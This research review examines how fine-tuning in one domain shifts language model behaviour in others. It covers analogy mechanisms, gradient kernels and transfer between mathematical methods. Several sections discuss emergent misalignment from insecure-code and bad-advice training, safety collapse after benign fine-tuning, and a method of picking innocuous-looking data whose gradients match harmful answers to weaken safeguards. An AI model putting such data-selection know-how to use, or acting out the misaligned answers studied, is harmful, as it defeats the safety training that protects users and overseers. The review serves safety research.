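The order in which a network learns things can determine whether it generalizes. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studied inferences in which a network learns, for example, that chairs are used for resting, that sofas are used for resting, and that sofas are furniture. The network must then infer what category chairs belong to. The two statements about resting establish that chairs and sofas are similar, and the statement about furniture gives an attribute of sofas.

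The researchers proved that a simplified transformer block can apply a fact about one entity to a similar entity. The vectors for all entities start at right angles to each other. If the network learns the similarity first, "chair" and "sofa" have to produce the same output, so training turns their internal features in the same direction, and the cosine between them approaches 1. When the network then learns that sofas are furniture, it reads "furniture" from a feature that chairs also have, so it classifies chairs as furniture without being trained to do so. Training on everything at once has the same result.

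In the unfavourable order, the network first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture. Training on these facts does not align the two, so the cosine stays near 0. When the network later learns that sofas are also for resting, it attaches that fact to the existing feature for sofas. It has then learned all three facts but still performs at chance on the question about chairs.

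The team tested the prediction by training GPT-2 on artificial data and fine-tuning three pretrained models on sentences like those above.

| Model | Everything at once | Similarity first | Similarity completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 84% | 75% | 34% |

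The percentages are success rates on the final inference. The features of the two entities were also less similar in the last column than in the others, but in the largest model this difference became clear only when the researchers compared the strongest fifth of certain activations. Cosine similarity over the full activations separated the conditions less well, so it may predict transfer poorly.

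The unfavourable order hurt the pretrained models less than GPT-2. Their pretraining data probably included many similar sentences about chairs and sofas, so the two may have been partly aligned from the start. The proof also makes the failure more complete than it would otherwise be, because it freezes the attention layer, where alignment would form, during the second phase. GPT-2 still failed without this restriction.

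Fine-tuning follows pretraining, and this order usually favours generalization. Pretraining on large amounts of text can teach a model that doctors and financial advisers do similar things. Fine-tuning then adds an attribute to one of them, such as giving harmful recommendations. If pretraining has aligned the two, the attribute should carry over to the other. The result also suggests that a behaviour would not carry over to another subject if the model learns that the two are similar only after fine-tuning.

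The alignments a model has formed by the end of pretraining would then largely determine where a fine-tuned behaviour can spread, and researchers can examine them before any fine-tuning. But an attribute will transfer between any two things with similar features, whether those features reflect shared relations, topic or format. Chairs and sofas, for example, belong to the same topic. In Gentner's terms, "used for resting" is also closer to a shared attribute than to a shared system of relations, although Xu and colleagues argue that their definition covers relational analogies too.

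The same account explains why networks often fail to chain facts. A network that learns that A leads to B and B leads to C may not infer that A leads to C, because it can represent B differently as an answer than as a question. Hinton had noted that his networks represented the same concept differently in different roles. When Xu and colleagues added training examples that mapped B to itself, GPT-2's success rate on such chains rose from 0% to 99.7%.

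### The same arrangement in different directions

Xu and colleagues' mechanism requires two things to point in the same direction. Two domains can have the same internal arrangement but point in different directions, like the two triangles in the invented example of the doctor and the adviser. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a shared arrangement "similarity" and a shared set of directions "alignment" in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. If two domains are aligned, a rule for reading information out of one also works in the other.

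Their theory of translation assumes that sentences have a hierarchy of structure, and that languages share the abstract upper levels but differ in the lower ones, such as vocabulary. The team built pairs of artificial languages with four levels, varied how many they shared, and trained eight-layer transformers on them. The arrangement of sentences with the same meanings was most similar across languages in the middle layers, where the networks had computed the abstract levels but not yet converted them back into words. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels, and it appeared even between two networks that had each learned only one of the languages.

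Alignment arose only when enough of the training sentences mixed the two languages, so that parts of one appeared in the context of the other. Shared structure alone therefore gave the networks matching arrangements but not a common set of directions.

Medicine and finance seem likely to become aligned, because texts about both use words like "risk" and "recommend" and some texts, such as those on health insurance, cover both domains. If such mixed texts cause the alignment, it should depend on how often two domains appear in the same text as well as on how closely their relations match. Two domains with high structural overlap that rarely appear together might then show less transfer than the overlap predicts.

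### Names and roles in large models

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) looked for separate representations of relations in 11 open models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model two facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a relationship that followed from them. The questions covered 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually answer correctly, and did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

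To find out how the models stored the relations, the team combined activations from different prompts. A second prompt stated that Daisy has daughter Eve and that Eve has daughter Fiona. The researchers took the activations at the first mention of Eve, substituted them for those at the first mention of Beth, and asked the model who Eve's mother was. If a model stores the relation as a fact about Eve, her activations should encode "daughter of Daisy". If it stores roles separately from names, Eve should take Beth's place.

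The models answered as if Eve's mother were Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, even though the second sentence still named Beth as Carol's mother. Eve had replaced Beth throughout the family, which a record of word order could not explain. The same pattern held in every setting and in every model that could do the task.

Qin and colleagues then tested whether names and roles combine by simple addition:

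$$a(\text{name},\text{role}) \approx \varphi(\text{name}) + \psi(\text{role})$$

If a neural network represents relations apart from the things related, then subtracting a name's activations in one role from its activations in another should cancel the name and leave only the difference between the roles. Researchers added this difference to the activations of one person in an unrelated family and subtracted it from those of another. In most settings and models, the model then answered as if the two people had exchanged roles.

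Generalization by structure would need a separate component for roles. Later layers could then respond to "the person who receives the advice" whoever that person is, so a change in the response would affect every such person. However, the researchers moved names and roles only between prompts that described the same kind of structure, such as from one family tree to another. The results don't show whether the network represents the role of mother in a family tree similarly to the role of, say, manager in a company. Transfer from medicine to finance depends on this similarity between roles in different kinds of structure.

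The models also stored mostly direct links between pairs of people and combined them when a question required it. Editing a small part of what a model retrieves could make it identify Beth as Alice's daughter but Daisy as Beth's mother. A person reasoning from a single picture of the family could not hold both beliefs. Gentner's theory gives most weight to connected systems of relations, and it is uncertain how far separate links can substitute for them.

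### When the relation is missing

Models also fail at analogies, and the failures show whether relations affect the outcome. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested three models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on problems such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only problems for which the model knew both authors and could not guess the answer without the first pair. For each model, they compared 500 problems it solved with 500 it got wrong.

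The researchers copied activations from these problems into a new prompt that led the model to describe what they contained. In both groups, the activations held information about the things themselves, such as that Jane Austen was a novelist. Information about the relation between them, such as "author of", was much scarcer when the model got the problem wrong.

In two further experiments, the team tried to correct the errors. They first replaced the first pair in the prompt with one that had the same relation, taken from a problem the model had solved. This corrected between 32.3% and 38.4% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. For the errors that remained, they copied the activations of the second term, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as". This corrected another 25.9% to 38.1%, using whichever combination of layers worked best.

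Some errors came from failing to extract the relation and others from failing to pass it on. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who find it fairly easy to apply a relation once they have identified it. Evidence that a model represents a relation therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it in a new case.

The team also tested whether models match stories by structure or by surface similarity. Each model read a short story and had to choose between an analogous story with few shared words and a misleading one with similar nouns. For each pair of stories, the researchers counted how often a word in one and a word in the other were each other's closest match in the model's activations. The original story matched the analogous one better when the model chose correctly, especially in the middle layers, but matched the misleading one better in most layers when the model chose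 wrongly. So the same model can match stories by their relations in one case and by surface similarity in another.

### One vector for a relation

Other researchers have tried to represent a whole relation as a single vector. Todd and colleagues found in 2023 that about ten attention heads account for much of a model's ability to infer a relation from examples. The sum of these heads' average outputs is called a function vector. When researchers add the vector for "opposite" to the activations for "rich", with no examples in the prompt, the model tends to answer "poor".

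In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained function vectors further without changing the model's weights. For many relations, they needed only 10 word pairs. On six simple relations, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered 5.1% of new questions correctly without a vector, 42.3% with the original vectors and 75.2% with the trained ones.

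Weighted combinations of these vectors also helped with relations outside the training set, mostly on far analogies such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth". On these, they raised top-five accuracy by 14.5 to 20.5 percentage points in GPT-2 and two Llama models. They made little difference on analogies within one domain, where word associations often suffice.

Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to fine-tuning, because training on a few examples of a relation improved performance on other examples. But the design favours that outcome. The model adds the same vector whatever the input word, which makes it hard to learn each pair separately. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more parameters and doesn't have this constraint.

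Even if adding a vector to a model works, the model may not normally solve the problem that way. An old theory holds that a good analogy forms a parallelogram, so that the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as from "king" to "queen". Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, had six language models complete 846 analogies and asked people to rate a large share of the results. People tended to give higher ratings to answers that better fitted a parallelogram in GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words occur together.

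The fit in the language models' own activations predicted the ratings much less well than the fit in GloVe. The standardized effect was 0.193 for GloVe and between 0.033 and 0.094 for the four models whose activations the researchers could examine. Liu and colleagues found little evidence that the models solve these problems using internal parallelograms. Qin and colleagues found additive structure, but for roles that a prompt had just assigned to arbitrary names. Models may represent long-familiar relations between word meanings differently.

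### Does learning follow the relations a model can use?

Most of the evidence from large models comes from prompting them or editing their activations while the weights stay fixed. It establishes that a model can use a relation separately from the things related, but not whether fine-tuning changes behaviour along those relations. Minegishi and colleagues similarly note that their own work does not establish that models exploit shared structure while they learn.

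The gap matters because a prompt contains much more than roles. When a model processes a question from a patient, its activations reflect the patient's role, the medical topic, the wording and the layout. Every example in a set of bad medical advice has all of these features, so the data alone do not determine which of them fine-tuning will tie the harmful behaviour to. It could be the topic, even in a model that represents the role of adviser well.

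## Why would training in one domain change behaviour in another?

Fine-tuning a model on medicine changes weights that it also uses for finance. How much its financial answers change depends on how much prompts in the two domains rely on the same weights in the same way. For a single small training step, a formula approximates the size of the change.

### One training step

Suppose that a network turns an input x into a single number f(x), such as its tendency to give a harmful answer. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast f(x) would change if that weight increased. Now train the network on one input u with target y, using the squared error ½(y − f(u))² as the loss. Gradient descent moves the weights θ a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

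$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\bigl(y-f(u)\bigr)\,\nabla f(u)$$

where η is the step size. The new weights also change the output for any other input v. To a first approximation, that output moves by the inner product of its own gradient with Δθ (the numerator in the formula for cosine similarity):

$$\Delta f(v)\approx\eta\,\bigl(y-f(u)\bigr)\,K(v,u),\qquad K(v,u)=\nabla f(v)\cdot\nabla f(u)$$

The change in the output for the untrained input v is therefore the step size times the error times the inner product of the two gradients, which is called the neural tangent kernel. With a step size of 0.1, an error of 1 and a kernel of 0.5, the output for v rises by 0.05. If the kernel is 0, the output for v does not change, and if it is negative, the output moves in the opposite direction.

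A language model produces a probability for each of thousands of possible next words. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the corresponding formula:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid v)=-\eta\,A(v)\,K(v,u)\,G(u)+O(\eta^2)$$

Here π is the model's predicted probabilities, and G(u) is the error, which is those probabilities minus the correct answer. A(v) accounts for the constraint that the probabilities for v must add up to 1. K is now a table with an entry for every pair of possible words. The last term covers effects that shrink with the square of the step size.

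The error term sets the direction of the change. Good and bad medical advice can answer exactly the same questions, yet training on them pushes the model in different directions. Comparing prompts alone can therefore indicate where behaviour is likely to change, but not whether it will get better or worse. Transfer can also be stronger from medicine to finance than from finance to medicine, because the kernel is the same both ways but the errors and the model's existing probabilities usually differ.

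The kernel is also different from the activation similarity defined earlier. For a single weight matrix, the gradient is the product of the activation a that enters the matrix and a signal δ, which measures how strongly the final output depends on each of the matrix's results. The contribution of that matrix to the kernel is

$$(a_v\cdot a_u)\,(\delta_v\cdot\delta_u)$$

with a sum over pairs of word positions when the inputs are texts. If two prompts have activations with an inner product of 0.9 but signals with an inner product of 0.1, the contribution is only 0.09. Representational distance captures the first factor and misses the second.

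### Topic against relation in a toy model

An invented example shows how the kernel depends on shared relations and shared topics. Each prompt has a vector x of length 1, made up of a relation part with squared length r² and a topic part with squared length 1 − r². The parts for different relations are at right angles to each other, as are the parts for different topics. The output is f(x) = w·x, where the weights w start at zero. The gradient with respect to w is x, so the kernel is the inner product of the two prompts' vectors.

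Suppose training on bad medical advice raises the output there to 1, which stands for full harm. The output for financial advice, which has the same relation but a new topic, then rises to r². The output for a summary of a medical text, which has the same topic but a new relation, rises to 1 − r². At r² = 0.2, harm spreads more by topic, reaching 0.2 for financial advice and 0.8 for medical summaries. At r² = 0.7, it spreads more by relation, reaching 0.7 for financial advice and 0.3 for the summaries. Medical and financial advice have the same structural overlap in both cases because they share the same relations, so the results differ only because a different share of the vector encodes the relation.

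The outputs also depend on the training data. The next table shows them for three training sets, where "harmless" examples have a target of 0.

| Training data | Financial advice, r² = 0.2 | Medical summaries, r² = 0.2 | Financial advice, r² = 0.7 | Medical summaries, r² = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Bad medical and bad legal advice | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
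| Bad medical advice, harmless medical summaries | 0.56 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |

Adding bad legal advice to bad medical advice increases the spread to finance because both sets strengthen the weights for the shared relation, while only one set strengthens the weights for each topic. People benefited from two stories mainly when they compared them, but gradient descent gets some benefit from variety without comparison. Adding harmless medical summaries has a larger effect when the relation part is small. The medical topic no longer distinguishes harmful examples from harmless ones, so the model has to rely more on the relation. Structural overlap can therefore predict spread only to the extent that the model encodes the shared relation and the loss gradient changes the weights for it.

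Real prompts also share features regardless of topic or relation, such as a user asking and an assistant replying. If every prompt's vector contained the same component, with squared length c², it would add c² to every inner product. Training on any prompt would then slightly affect behaviour on every prompt, which is how a general change of character would appear in this model.

### What language models treat as similar

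Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated the formula on handwritten digits. When a network trains on an image of a 4, it also becomes more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because it processes the two images similarly. Its predictions hardly change for images that look nothing like a 4.

They then fine-tuned language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions and answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the models gave to various alternatives to the correct answer. Rephrasings of the correct answer became more probable at first, as the kernel predicts. A random English sentence did too, presumably because it was normal English. Scrambled words became less probable from the start. Later, most of the alternatives became less probable because the errors had shrunk and the correct answer was taking probability from everything else.

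However, answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more likely. A model could therefore answer one question with part of the answer to another, which Ren and Sutherland suggest as a cause of some hallucinations. They also found that the models treated all answers written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much their meanings differed, so similarity in style apparently mattered more than similarity in content.

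Texts that look unrelated can also have similar gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues searched ordinary instruction data for examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the success rate of attacks on the model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The chosen examples contained nothing harmful and were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions, which suggests that the link was shared format more than shared relational structure.

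Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to the insecure-code experiment. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient matched those of the misaligned answers better 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. The team computed these gradients after both models had been trained on insecure code, so that training may explain part of the match.

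In a second experiment, the team took Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and deleted the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack. The deleted examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems.

### Features that share directions

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the features inside an activation. (The study of analogy in small transformers is a different paper with the same first author.) A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to something recognizable, such as file permissions or swearing. Models represent more features than an activation has entries, so the directions cannot all be at right angles.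 This crowding is called superposition, and features that often occur together in text tend to have similar directions.

Suppose an activation h is a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ. Fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activation by some amount α along the insecure-code direction. The strength of any other feature j then changes by

$$\Delta f_j = d_j\cdot\Delta h\approx\alpha\,(d_j\cdot d_{\text{insecure}})$$

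The inner product of two directions of length 1 is their cosine similarity. If that cosine is 0.2, strengthening the insecure-code feature by 1 also strengthens feature j by 0.2. If j is a harmful feature, harmful behaviour could increase even though no training example contained any.

Minegishi and colleagues identified features using sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. They took the 100 features most associated with insecure code and the 100 most associated with toxic text, matched each feature with its nearest counterpart in the other group, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. They repeated the comparison with secure code in place of insecure code. They also fine-tuned each model on both kinds of code and counted its misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. None of the models gave misaligned answers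 before fine-tuning.

| Model | Secure code: cosine | Secure code: misaligned answers | Insecure code: cosine | Insecure code: misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.047 | 56 | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.044 | 16 | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.051 | 0 | 0.139 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.045 | 11 | 0.303 | 35 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.076 | 11 | 0.168 | 81 |

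In each comparison, training on the dataset closer to the toxic features, as measured by cosine, produced more misaligned answers. This held for insecure code against secure code in all five models. It also held in the smallest Gemma model for bad advice about health, careers and law, which had cosines of 0.25 to 0.28, against about 0.05 for good advice.

The insecure-code cosine was much less informative about the amount of harm. The Gemma models fall in the expected order, but across all five models the cosine's correlation with the number of misaligned answers is only about 0.03. Llama has by far the highest cosine but fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. Each family has its own dictionary of features, which may make cosines hard to compare between families.

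Secure code is a bigger problem for the theory. Fine-tuning on it produced 56 misaligned answers in the smallest Gemma model, more than half as many as insecure code did, although its features were far from the toxic ones. Something other than closeness to toxic features must have caused those answers. In the largest Gemma model, the cosine between the secure-code and toxic features was slightly higher, but there were no misaligned answers.

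The derivation also does not explain why changing the weights should strengthen the insecure-code feature on a question about boredom or marriage. The team did observe this on the eight questions, where activations moved rapidly towards the insecure-code features early in training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training and evaluation prompts. The kernel offers a reason, since the effect of a weight change carries over to prompts whose gradients overlap with those of the training prompts. However, the features labelled toxic mostly promote swear words, and a misaligned answer such as a plan to start a cult need not contain any.

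#### The filtering test

Minegishi and colleagues also tried to prevent the misalignment. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, while removing a random half left 84. In the 9-billion-parameter model, misaligned answers fell from 62 to 27 with the filter and to 53 with random removal.

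This would be strong evidence if the filter had found the dangerous examples among otherwise similar ones, but it may simply have separated insecure code from secure code. Training the smaller model on secure code alone produced 56 misaligned answers, almost exactly as many as training it on the filtered data. However, the filtered model predicted insecure code as well as the randomly filtered model did, which would be surprising if its training data had contained hardly any. Applying the filter only to insecure examples would show whether it can pick out the dangerous ones.

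A language model asked to pick out dangerous examples did about as well, leaving 59 misaligned answers. It was instructed to ignore code that was merely buggy or poorly written, so the comparison may not have been fair.

The paper describes its analysis as primarily correlational, and the team did not test whether moving features closer together or further apart changed behaviour. If their account is right, it favours a rival explanation to shared relational structure. They suggest that the features for insecure code and toxic language may be close together because people discuss bad coding practices in heated forum posts. Two features can become close in this way without any match between roles or relations.

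### When the first step is misleading

The one-step formula assumes that the gradients stay roughly the same as the weights change. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study what can happen when they do not. They define a safety behaviour by a set of ideal answers, and damage to it as the fall in the average log-probability of those answers. They also assume that the model starts at the best possible point for this behaviour. As at the top of a hill, a tiny step in any direction then costs almost nothing, and the damage depends on how sharply the ground curves away:

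$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answers respond to movement in each direction. Springer and colleagues found that a few sensitive directions account for most of this curvature.

In the first-order regime, the fine-tuning gradient already points partly along a sensitive direction. If c is the size of that part, the weights move about ct in that direction after training for time t, and the damage grows as c²t². In the second-order regime, the gradient starts almost at right angles to all the sensitive directions, so the model seems safe at first, but the gradient turns as the weights move and can turn towards a sensitive direction.

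A network with two weights is enough to show this. Let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L(a,b)=-a-k\,a\,b$$

and suppose that only b affects safety. At the start both weights are 0, and the gradient has no component along b. Training therefore increases a alone. Once a is above 0, increasing b also lowers the loss, so b begins to grow:

$$a\approx t,\qquad b\approx\tfrac12kt^2,\qquad \text{damage}=\tfrac12\lambda b^2\approx\tfrac18\lambda k^2t^4$$

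where λ is the curvature along b. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, compared with 4 in the first-order regime. A score based on the initial gradient would be exactly 0 here, whatever the values of k and λ.

Springer and colleagues argue that damage grows as t⁴ whenever three conditions hold: there are a few sharp sensitive directions, the initial gradient is nearly at right angles to them, and the fine-tuning loss has enough curvature to bend the path towards them. Their proof doesn't establish this in general, because its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The law does hold when the damage is exactly quadratic in the weights, as in the example above.

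Their experiments fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven datasets. A judge scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. Full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems raised the score from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama. Bad medical advice raised it to 3.86 in Qwen and 3.65 in Llama. Maths problems share neither a topic nor any obvious relations with harmful requests, so neither surface similarity nor structural overlap would have predicted the damage to Qwen. Such damage is not inevitable, since Llama's score was 1.10 after fine-tuning on the maths problems with LoRA.

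The team also computed an overlap score, which combines the change in the weights with the Fisher matrix. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones, but with LoRA it showed no clear relation to harm. It depends on the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, so it can't be computed beforehand. The team never measured how strongly curvature bends the path, because that takes too much computation for models of this size, so curvature is only a possible cause of the damage they observed.

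### Scores computed once, before training

A kernel computed at the start of fine-tuning can describe the whole process only if it changes little, as it does in very wide networks trained with small steps. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that fine-tuning often behaved this way when the task was framed as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out exceptions in their results.

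*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a language model grows or shrinks during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same pattern, with a cosine above 0.99 between the earlier and later versions. Even with a cosine that high, the ranking of domains can change. For example, if the kernel between the training data and three domains is 1, 0.9 and 0.8 at the start and 1, 0.8 and 0.9 later, the cosine between the two lists is 0.996, but the second and third domains have swapped ranks. Ren and Sutherland's argument requires only that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. Their tests support this, although in language models they could estimate only a lower bound on the kernel.

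*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a score on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that measures how far the first training update would raise the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, on questions unrelated to the training data. Insecure code scored higher than the same code requested for educational purposes in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the part of the score common to both.

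The score did worse in comparisons between different kinds of data. Its value, as a cosine, was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for ordinary harmless chat, and 0.0316 for insecure code with the link between requests and replies destroyed. A random direction scored almost exactly 0, so every real text pushed the model slightly towards misaligned answers, much as a part common to all prompts would in the toy model.

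The score was better at predicting which questions would change most. Its correlation with the actual movement was still between 0.77 and 0.80 after 375 steps. Nadaf attributes most of this to some questions being easy to move whatever the training data. Such a score could help choose which questions to monitor, but it would be a poor way to choose between datasets. After training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational-code models 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of what the first step suggested.

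The point in training at which misalignment appears may also differ between datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from bad medical advice appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Misalignment from insecure code appeared later, and stopping early usually avoided it while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. A score computed before training is more likely to detect misalignment that appears early. A low score is weak evidence of safety, because the gradients may change direction later. Recomputing the score at checkpoints would catch some of these changes, but only after training had begun.

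## Do skills transfer by shared method or by shared topic?

Skills are easier to test than harmful behaviour because researchers can mark an answer right or wrong instead of asking another model to judge it. Mathematics is especially convenient because the same method can solve problems in different topics, and problems in the same topic can require different methods. Researchers can therefore train a model on problems that share only a method or only a topic with the test problems.

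### Method against topic in mathematics

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) combined each of two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), with each of two methods.

An invariant argument relies on a quantity that never changes. If someone keeps replacing two numbers on a board with their sum, the total stays the same, so the last number left equals the original total. The same idea works in probability. If a gambler starts with 3 coins and makes fair one-coin bets until reaching 0 or 10, the average number of coins stays at 3, so the chance of reaching 10 is 3/10. Double counting means counting one collection in two ways. At a party, adding up the number of hands each guest shook gives twice the number of handshakes.

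The two topics and two methods give four groups of problems, and each group took a turn as the test:

| Test problems | Same-method training | Same-topic training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariants (PI) | Combinatorics, invariants (CI) | Probability, double counting (PD) |
| Probability, double counting (PD) | Combinatorics, double counting (CD) | Probability, invariants (PI) |
| Combinatorics, invariants (CI) | Probability, invariants (PI) | Combinatorics, double counting (CD) |
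| Combinatorics, double counting (CD) | Probability, double counting (PD) | Combinatorics, invariants (CI) |

This rotation prevents one unusually good training set from deciding the result. Suppose that accuracy on test group τ after training on source group σ is a sum of four parts:

$$A(\sigma\to\tau)=\mu+u_\sigma+v_\tau+w_{\sigma,\tau}$$

where μ is a constant, u is the quality of the training set, v is the easiness of the test set and w is whatever depends on the particular pair. Subtracting same-topic from same-method accuracy removes v in each row of the table. Adding up the four rows then removes u, because each training set appears once in each column:

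$$(u_{CI}-u_{PD})+(u_{CD}-u_{PI})+(u_{PI}-u_{CD})+(u_{PD}-u_{CI})=0$$

Only the pair effects remain. They include shared method and shared topic, but also any accidental likeness between two groups.

The researchers built 2,000 problems, 500 in each of four groups, and trained each model on 450 worked solutions from one group. They trained five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, using three random seeds. Another 800 problems paired each of two topics, number theory and geometry, with each of two other methods. The complement method counts the unwanted cases and subtracts them from the total. Under the pigeonhole principle, if there are more objects than boxes, some box contains at least two objects.

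The next table shows the average change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points. The leads were calculated before rounding.

| Model | Probability and combinatorics: same method | Same topic | Lead | Number theory and geometry: same method | Same topic | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | +9.9 | −6.3 | 16.2 | +4.0 | −11.7 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | +14.4 | +4.0 | 10.5 | +18.1 | +2.1 | 16.0 |
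| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | +17.3 | +7.1 | 10.2 | +17.7 | +3.1 | 14.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +11.5 | +2.4 | 9.1 | +13.1 | +1.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | +10.9 | +2.8 | 8.2 | +14.9 | +1.9 | 13.0 |

Same-method training beat same-topic training by an average of 10.8 points in probability and combinatorics, and by 14.3 in number theory and geometry. It led in all 40 combinations of model and test group. With full fine-tuning, four of the models showed a similar lead of 11.1 points, but Mistral failed to learn under those settings. In a smaller check with one seed, the average gain from same-method training rose from 9.7 to 13.3 points when the training set grew from 150 to 450 examples, while the gain from same-topic training stayed at about 2.

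The lead varied widely by method, which the averages don't show. In number theory and geometry, it averaged about 25 points on pigeonhole problems and 4 on complement problems. One explanation is that training on pigeonhole problems improves results more on every test. If sharing a method adds about 14 points and pigeonhole training adds about 10.5 points more than complement training on any test, the leads would be 24.5 and 3.5. The rotation would cancel that advantage in the average. But pigeonhole arguments may also transfer between topics better than complement arguments do, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

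### Why same-topic training hurt Qwen

Qwen was the only model that same-topic training made worse on average, but it was also the only one with much accuracy to lose. Before training, Qwen solved between 27% and 66% of each test group, while the other four models solved at most 4% of any group. Goudarzi and colleagues caution that such low scores partly reflect prompting and the way their program extracted answers, and training on any worked solutions could help with both.

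Rearranging Qwen's results by training set shows what each trained version gained and lost:

| Qwen trained on | Same method, other topic | Same topic, other method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariants | +22.0 | −6.7 |
| Combinatorics, invariants | +8.9 | −6.0 |
| Probability, double counting | +9.1 | −6.5 |
| Combinatorics, double counting | −0.3 | −5.9 |
| Number theory, complement | +11.5 | −19.8 |
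| Geometry, complement | +3.8 | −28.8 |
| Number theory, pigeonhole | −3.7 | +0.5 |
| Geometry, pigeonhole | +4.2 | +1.3 |

The version trained on number theory with the complement method improved by 11.5 points on complement problems in geometry but lost 19.8 points on pigeonhole problems in number theory. The loss more likely came from Qwen using the complement method on problems that needed a different one than from general damage from fine-tuning, which would have lowered both scores. *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual tasks and games for training models, reports the same pattern in its worst cases of negative transfer, where training taught a default strategy that was wrong for the new task. However, Goudarzi and colleagues scored only final answers, so we don't know which methods Qwen tried. The results for the two pigeonhole versions also don't fit this explanation.

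The losses may have been larger because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote all the solutions. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a related 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions to programming problems. The model did worst on unrelated problems when a smaller gpt-oss model had written the solutions, and better when it trained on its own correct solutions.

### Method or wording?

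Surface similarity is unlikely to have caused the transfer, because the same-method training problems looked less like the test problems than the same-topic ones did. Goudarzi and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, to find the most similar training problem for each test problem. In probability and combinatorics, the average cosine similarity between these pairs was 0.739 for same-topic training sets and 0.705 for same-method ones. In number theory and geometry, it was 0.727 and 0.544. The same-topic sets were also more similar to the test problems on a measure based on shared words.

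The one exception among the four groups in probability and combinatorics was combinatorics problems with invariants, where the most similar statement came from the same-method set slightly more often (53% against 47%). Same-method training also had its largest lead there, at 19.5 points. Surface similarity may have contributed to that lead, but it can't explain leads of 5.6 to 12 points in the other three groups.

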